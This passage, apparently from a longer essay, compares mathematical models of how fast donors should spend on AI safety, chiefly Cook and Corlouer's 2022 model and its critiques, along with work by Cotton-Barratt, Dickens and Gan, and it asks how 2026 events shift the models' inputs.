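### What would change each side's mind?

People who favour waiting need evidence that outsiders can turn money into good safety research by buying AI labour. A donor could test this now by giving a human team and a team of AI agents the same research question and budget. Reviewers would judge the reports without knowing which team wrote them, and the donor could repeat the test every six months with new questions. MacAskill's case would be stronger if the agents improved rapidly. If they produced more reports but still had to wait for one real-world result after another,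 his own main worry would be coming true.

Access to models matters just as much. Manifund and its supporters should give more weight to waiting if AI companies sign enforceable contracts that let outside safety researchers use their best models as soon as their own staff do. MacAskill should give waiting less weight if the companies keep their best models to themselves for long periods, or if computing power becomes too expensive for charities.

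The growth of other people's giving will also provide evidence. If safety spending is now about $400 million a year, it would have to grow 27-fold, to about $11 billion a year, to cancel a tenfold return. If Anthropic's donors approach that level in 2028 while AI shares have risen much less than tenfold, Manifund's prediction will look right. If they give away only 1% of their wealth a year, mostly to other causes, a donor who waited will have lost little to competition.

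Mowshowitz's objection is the hardest to test in advance. He would change his mind only if he saw a period when AI was rapidly transforming research, people could still affect the outcome, and important safety projects were short of money. A donor who wants to be ready for such a period has to save some money before knowing whether it will happen.

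## What do models of the best spending schedule conclude?

Several researchers have built mathematical models of how quickly funders should spend on AI safety. In all of these models, funders should spend faster if AGI is likely to come soon. The models are weaker evidence that money loses value if it is spent late, because that loss is only a guess in the most detailed model.

### How Cook and Corlouer's model works

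*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents the most detailed model. In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI safety and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year, the funder divides the money between research, influence over AI developers, and savings. Research includes technical knowledge and trained researchers. Influence ranges from personal contacts at AI companies to laws.

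Let M be the funder's money in millions of dollars, R the stock of research and I the stock of influence. The funder spends x_R a year on research and x_I on influence. With the main guesses filled in, the yearly changes are:

M′ = rM − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

I′ = c · x_I^0.2 · I^0.3 − 0.25I

The funder starts with $4 billion, which grows at a rate r that begins at 20% a year and eventually falls to 8.5%. Doubling the research budget produces 23% more new research each year, since 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23. About 3% of existing research goes out of date each year. Doubling the influence budget produces 15% more new influence. Influence is easier to gain for a funder who already has some, but half of it disappears in less than three years, for example because new AI companies overtake the ones the funder knows. The factor c stands for competition.

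The saturation tables in earlier sections use the same research exponent of 0.3, for which Cook and Corlouer give a 90% range of 0.1 to 0.6. With an exponent of 0.6, an extra dollar would keep 40% of its value if total spending grew tenfold, twice the share in those tables.

Research and influence together determine how prepared the field is:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight on research, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. At the chosen value of 0.3, more research only partly makes up for a lack of influence. If AGI arrives at that moment, the chance that it goes well is

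Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

This is an S-shaped curve. Extra preparation helps most when the chance of success is near 50%, and little when the field is far from ready or success is almost certain. S₀ is the preparedness needed for a 50% chance, and l sets how steep the curve is. If AGI had arrived in 2022, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. To reach 50%, the field would need about 5 more units of preparedness in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case.

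The funder then chooses the schedule that maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−dt) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. The discount rate d is 2% a year, mainly to allow for other disasters that would make the work useless.

Even on the best schedule, a dollar does less good the later it is spent, because saved money grows. If savings grow by 20% a year, a dollar spent next year does about 17% less good than a dollar spent now, after accounting for the risk that AGI arrives first.

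### Competition and the fire alarm

As more groups try to influence AI developers, and more companies become able to build AGI, the same spending buys less influence. Cook and Corlouer represented this with a factor, c, which they set at 1 in 2015, when Open Philanthropy began making grants in the area, and at 0.6 in 2022. They guessed that it would eventually fall to 0.02. More money can't easily make up for such a fall. If c halved from 0.6 to 0.3, the funder would have to spend 32 times as much to gain new influence at the same rate, because new influence scales with spending to the power of 0.2, and 32^0.2 = 2.

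This factor is the closest the model comes to representing crowding in, and it applies only to influence. In the model, the number of new funders doesn't affect how useful research money is.

The model can also include a fire alarm, a signal from which the funder learns exactly how long remains before AGI. The funder then spends part of the remaining money at a steady rate until AGI arrives. To estimate the length of this period, Cook and Corlouer imagined a leading laboratory that had built AGI but was holding it back for safety reasons, and asked how far behind a less cautious laboratory would be. They guessed six months, with a 90% range of one month to two years. They also guessed that the funder could spend only 10% of its money in that time, because it might doubt the alarm, own assets it couldn't sell quickly, or be unable to make payments fast enough.

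A fire alarm is much more specific than recognition, because it shows when AGI will arrive. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 convinced many people that AI was dangerous, but it didn't show when AGI would arrive.

After the alarm, extra money achieves much less:

| Type of spending | Exponent before the alarm | Exponent after the alarm | Gain from doubling the money before | Gain from doubling the money after |
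|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.3 | 0.05 | 23% | 3.5% |
| Influence | 0.2 | 0.1 | 15% | 7% |

If the funder's AI shares had risen fivefold, spending five times as much during the alarm would produce only 8% more research, compared with 62% more for the same increase in spending before the alarm.

These low exponents are Cook's guesses. He wrote that he had thought about each input for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". He expected panic and poor coordination, useful research that people could do only inside secure laboratories, and companies that had become wary of outsiders. He and Corlouer also listed reasons why late money might do more good than early money. People would know what AGI looked like, some would work harder, and AI developers might be more willing to listen. The cheap AI labour that William MacAskill describes on the Forethought podcast would be another reason.

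### What the funder should spend

The main results assume that there is no fire alarm, so the low exponents don't affect them. The table shows the best average spending rate for 2022–2030 as a share of the funder's capital. The figures in brackets show how much better the best schedule does than spending 4% a year forever.

| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (38% better) | 30% (39% better) | 35% (12% better) |
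| 2040 | 18% (18% better) | 12% (15% better) | 6–8% (6% better) |
| 2050 | 15% (12% better) | 10% (12% better) | 5–9% (2% better) |

The hard case has ranges because Cook and Corlouer give slightly different figures in different places. They estimated that AI safety funders were spending 1–3% of their capital a year, and recommended spending 5–35%. For a funder with $4 billion, the recommended range is $200 million to $1.4 billion a year.

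In the hard case, the best spending rate depends heavily on when AGI arrives. If AGI is likely by 2030, the funder has to spend quickly because there won't be another chance. If it is likely to come in 2050, the funder can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the S-curve.

The model also suggests that an extra billion dollars helps less when the field already has more money. Starting with $4 billion instead of $2 billion raises the discounted chance of success from 22% to 32%, or about 5 percentage points per billion. Starting with $40 billion instead of $6 billion raises it from 39% to 67%, or about 0.8 points per billion.

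Adding a fire alarm makes success more likely. Utility is 36% higher than with no alarm if the funder spends 10% of its money over six months, and 56% higher if it spends 20% over a year. The alarm also raises the best rate of early spending, which surprised Cook and Corlouer.

The 36% gain is a poor reason to save a very large sum, because most of the benefit comes from having some money ready. With exponents this low, a funder with a tenth as much money to spend during the alarm would still produce 89% as much new research and 79% as much new influence, other things being equal.

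In November 2022, Cook added a simulation that drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges he considered plausible. The best fixed spending rate was 4–6% of capital a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until then and 6% afterwards. These rates are much lower than most of those in the table, though Cook warned that he had used few samples.

This simulation allowed spending after an alarm and gave late money the same exponents as early money. Cook thought that leaving out the alarm would probably have raised the best spending rate. In the main model, by contrast, adding an alarm had raised it. This may be because an alarm encourages saving only if large sums are still useful after it. If so, whether to save for an alarm depends mostly on the late exponents, which are among the least certain inputs.

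Cook and Corlouer built a second model, in which the community has a single stock of things that grow, such as money, skills and trust, and can use it up on urgent work that soon goes out of date. In this model, the community should use up 5–10% of the stock each year if the median date for AGI is 2030, and at most about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050. The rest keeps growing, which fits the argument for using early money to build organisations.

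### What critics found wrong with the model

Cook and Corlouer think the biggest weakness of their main model is probably that it barely includes research by outsiders, such as academics. They argue that this doesn't matter if outsiders do little research, and that if outsiders do a lot, the funder's schedule hardly matters. But the objection to hedging involves a third case, in which outsiders do little research early and a great deal late. The funder's schedule could then matter very much, because early money would pay for work that nobody else was doing.

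The model also leaves out new donors, except as smooth growth in the money that the funder already controls. It can't represent a date in spring 2027 when thousands of Anthropic employees become free to sell their shares. Cook and Corlouer tried adding a flow of new funders and doubted that it would change their advice much. But their model adds new donors' money to the single funder's budget, so that funder can plan around it, while real donors have to guess what the others will do.

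A commenter who had modelled the same problem as a game between funders thought this simplification might be reasonable for AI safety, but only for someone who could direct the whole budget, because anyone who controls part of it has to consider how the other funders will respond. Cook replied that AI safety funders share a goal, and that their work probably doesn't change how much effort AI laboratories put into safety. The evidence from 2026 makes the second claim harder to accept, since companies may cut their own safety work if someone else is paying for the same work.

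The same commenter found a more basic mistake. How much late money can buy, compared with early money, depends on whether the user counts it in millions or billions of dollars. Suppose the funder spends $400 million a year on research, and ignore the bonus that the model gives for research already done:

| Unit of money | New research per year before the alarm | New research per year after the alarm |
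|---|---|---|
| Millions | 400^0.3 = 6.0 | 400^0.05 = 1.3 |
| Billions | 0.4^0.3 = 0.76 | 0.4^0.05 = 0.96 |

Late spending produces less than a quarter as much research as early spending if the user counts in millions, but the same spending produces more research late than early if the user counts in billions. The unit also changes the value ratio, k, of an extra research dollar, which at this level of spending is about 0.04 in millions and 0.21 in billions. The commenter thought the model's mistakes were large enough to make its numerical conclusions unreliable.

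Cook answered that this mistake doesn't affect the main results, because they include no spending after an alarm. He also said he had counted in millions, which avoids the reversal. In a future version, he expected to keep the same exponent throughout and multiply late spending by a constant, which would equal k at any given level of spending. Users would then have to state how much value a safety dollar loses, instead of hiding that assumption in an exponent. Cook added that if there will be many good ways to spend money after an alarm, his main results probably recommend spending too much early.

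Another commenter was suspicious of the result and asked why funders weren't already accepting weaker projects if that alone could do up to 35% more good. The commenter suggested that lavish spending might damage the movement's reputation, or that funders might already have paid for every project worth funding. In the model, the funder never runs out of projects, because there is always another one slightly worse than the last.

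In the model, the funder's savings grow at the same rate whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2060, so the model can't be used to compare an AI-linked asset with an ordinary one. Dickens's analysis of hedging has the opposite gap, because it includes AI shares but not k.

### Earlier and simpler models

Cotton-Barratt asked in 2015 which future people should prepare for, assuming they had to choose between AI that arrived within 20 years and AI that arrived 20 to 70 years later. He assumed that the value of extra work is inversely proportional to all the work that people will do on the problem. The value of preparing for early AI, divided by the value of preparing for late AI, is then the product of three ratios. He asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate each one, and took the medians:

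- how likely early AI is compared with late AI: 0.22
- how relevant today's work would be to early AI compared with late AI: 1.5
- how much total work late AI would receive compared with early AI: 10

Multiplying these gives about 3.3, so preparing for early AI was about three times as valuable as preparing for late AI, even though early AI was much less likely. In his other model, work done now causes the field to keep growing, and preparing for late AI was about one and a half times as valuable as preparing for early AI.

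The ratio of 10 has the same effect as crowding in, because it assumes that more people will work on a problem if they have more time. If a rush of new money cut the ratio to 3, the two kinds of work would be about equally valuable. Cotton-Barratt warned that using another person's estimates could reverse the answer.

His assumption about extra work is harsher than the saturation curve. If total work grew tenfold, k would be 0.10 under his assumption, compared with 0.20 under the curve. Manifund uses nearly the same assumption in its reply to MacAskill.

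In 2021, Michael Dickens built a simple model of whether to give now or later. In the model, donors who act together decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, and they invest the rest. AGI arrives at an unknown date, and it is safe only if the donors have paid for enough research by then. Nobody knows in advance how much research is enough.

| Median date for AGI | Best spending rate |
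|---|---|
| In 10 years | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| Around 2050 | Up to 3% a year |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Even with only a decade to go, Dickens's donors spend far less than the 25–35% in Cook and Corlouer's results, partly because they want money left over to spend on other good things if AGI turns out to be safe. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value and the donors spent a much larger share each decade. The model has no other funders and no fire alarm, and it assumes money turns into research instantly.

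In May 2026, Dickens considered how quickly to spend his own donor-advised fund, which may hold most of what he will ever give. He wants to donate the same amount every year until the singularity, but he doesn't know when that will be. If he gave a fifth of the original sum each year and earned no return, a singularity after three years would leave 40% of the money unspent. If it came after eight years, he would have nothing to give for the last three.

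### Should safety spending come early even during an intelligence explosion?

A newer model covers the period in which MacAskill wants donors to spend most of their money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and research that makes it safer. The period starts when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed.

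Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the risk of catastrophe at every later moment by e^(−S). Knowledge gained in the first month lowers the risk for all 17 remaining months, and later knowledge lowers it for less time, so the laboratory should do more of its safety research early, relative to the computing power it gives customers. Taking extra computing power from customers and using much of it early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in the main scenario, and from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous version.

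In this model, early work does more good even though late research is just as productive, so the result depends less on a guess about late returns than Cook and Corlouer's fire alarm does. But Gan notes that the advantage can disappear if safety research becomes more productive fast enough, and MacAskill expects AI labour to make that happen. Total computing power doubles every six months in the model, but this doesn't speed up safety research because progress is assumed to depend on the share of computing power that goes to safety.

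The 75% figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and isn't an estimate from data. Gan also contrasts the result with growth models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which a society moves resources towards safety as it gets richer.

Gan's model is about a laboratory's computing power, so it applies only loosely to donations. But if the same logic holds for research funded by donations, a donor who saves for the intelligence explosion should try to spend in its first months. Shares that the donor can't sell until the end of the explosion would be of little use.

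Other recent models estimate how much society should spend on safety but don't address timing. According to *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, a 2025 model by Jones implies spending at least 1.8% of GDP, while the United States spends about $1–2 billion a year, far less than 0.1% of GDP. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also concludes that the world spends much too little. These results don't settle the argument about hedging, because safety spending could be far too low both before and after AI progress becomes obvious, and an extra dollar could still do much less good afterward.

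### Which inputs did the events of 2026 change?

Updating Cook and Corlouer's answer in light of the news would require solving their model again, because its inputs interact. But we can say which way some of those inputs have moved.

| Input | Guess in 2022 | What had changed by November 2026 | Likely effect on the best rate of early spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of AGI | Median of 2030, 2040 or 2050 | Some forecasters expect it sooner | Higher |
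| Money for AI safety | $4 billion | Anthropic's founders and staff have pledged far more, but not all for safety | Higher |
| Competition for influence | 0.6, falling to 0.02 | Rival networks spent more than $110 million on the midterms, but politicians became more interested in AI | Unclear |
| Research by outsiders | Almost none | Laboratories and new institutes are doing more | Probably higher |
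| Returns after an alarm | Exponents of 0.05 and 0.1 | AI can do more research, but companies may keep their best models to themselves | Lower if donors can buy good AI labour |

The date probably matters most. In the medium case, moving the median date from 2040 to 2030 raises the best spending rate from 12% to 30%. A later extension of the model by Cook suggests that a funder gains almost nothing by following a new schedule if their confidence in an early date changes by less than 10 percentage points.

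More money raises the best spending rate because a richer funder can aim directly for the steep part of the S-curve. The $4 billion was part of the about $32 billion that Cook and Corlouer believed effective altruists had. More than half of that total was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, which collapsed within weeks of the model's publication. Anthropic's donors could replace that money many times over, but their pledges also depend heavily on the value of one company.

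The effect of competition on the best spending schedule depends on how much it has already raised the price of influence. If the price is still rising, funders should buy influence quickly. If most of the rise has already happened, the best time to buy has passed and there is less reason to rush. The midterms showed that more groups were competing, which lowers c, but a politician who had ignored AI in 2022 might have welcomed advice in 2026, which would raise it.

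Research done by others is harder to include in these models. Cook and Corlouer suggest representing the chance that someone else solves the problem first with a higher discount rate, which favours spending early. This makes sense for work that laboratories are likely to do anyway, but less sense for methods of verifying a treaty, which few of the new funders support.

The guess that a funder could spend only 10% of its money during an alarm looks realistic for Anthropic's employees until the limits on selling their shares end in 2027. If an alarm came in January 2027, much of the new money would arrive too late to use. If it came that summer, most employees could sell, but they would all be looking for good projects at the same time.
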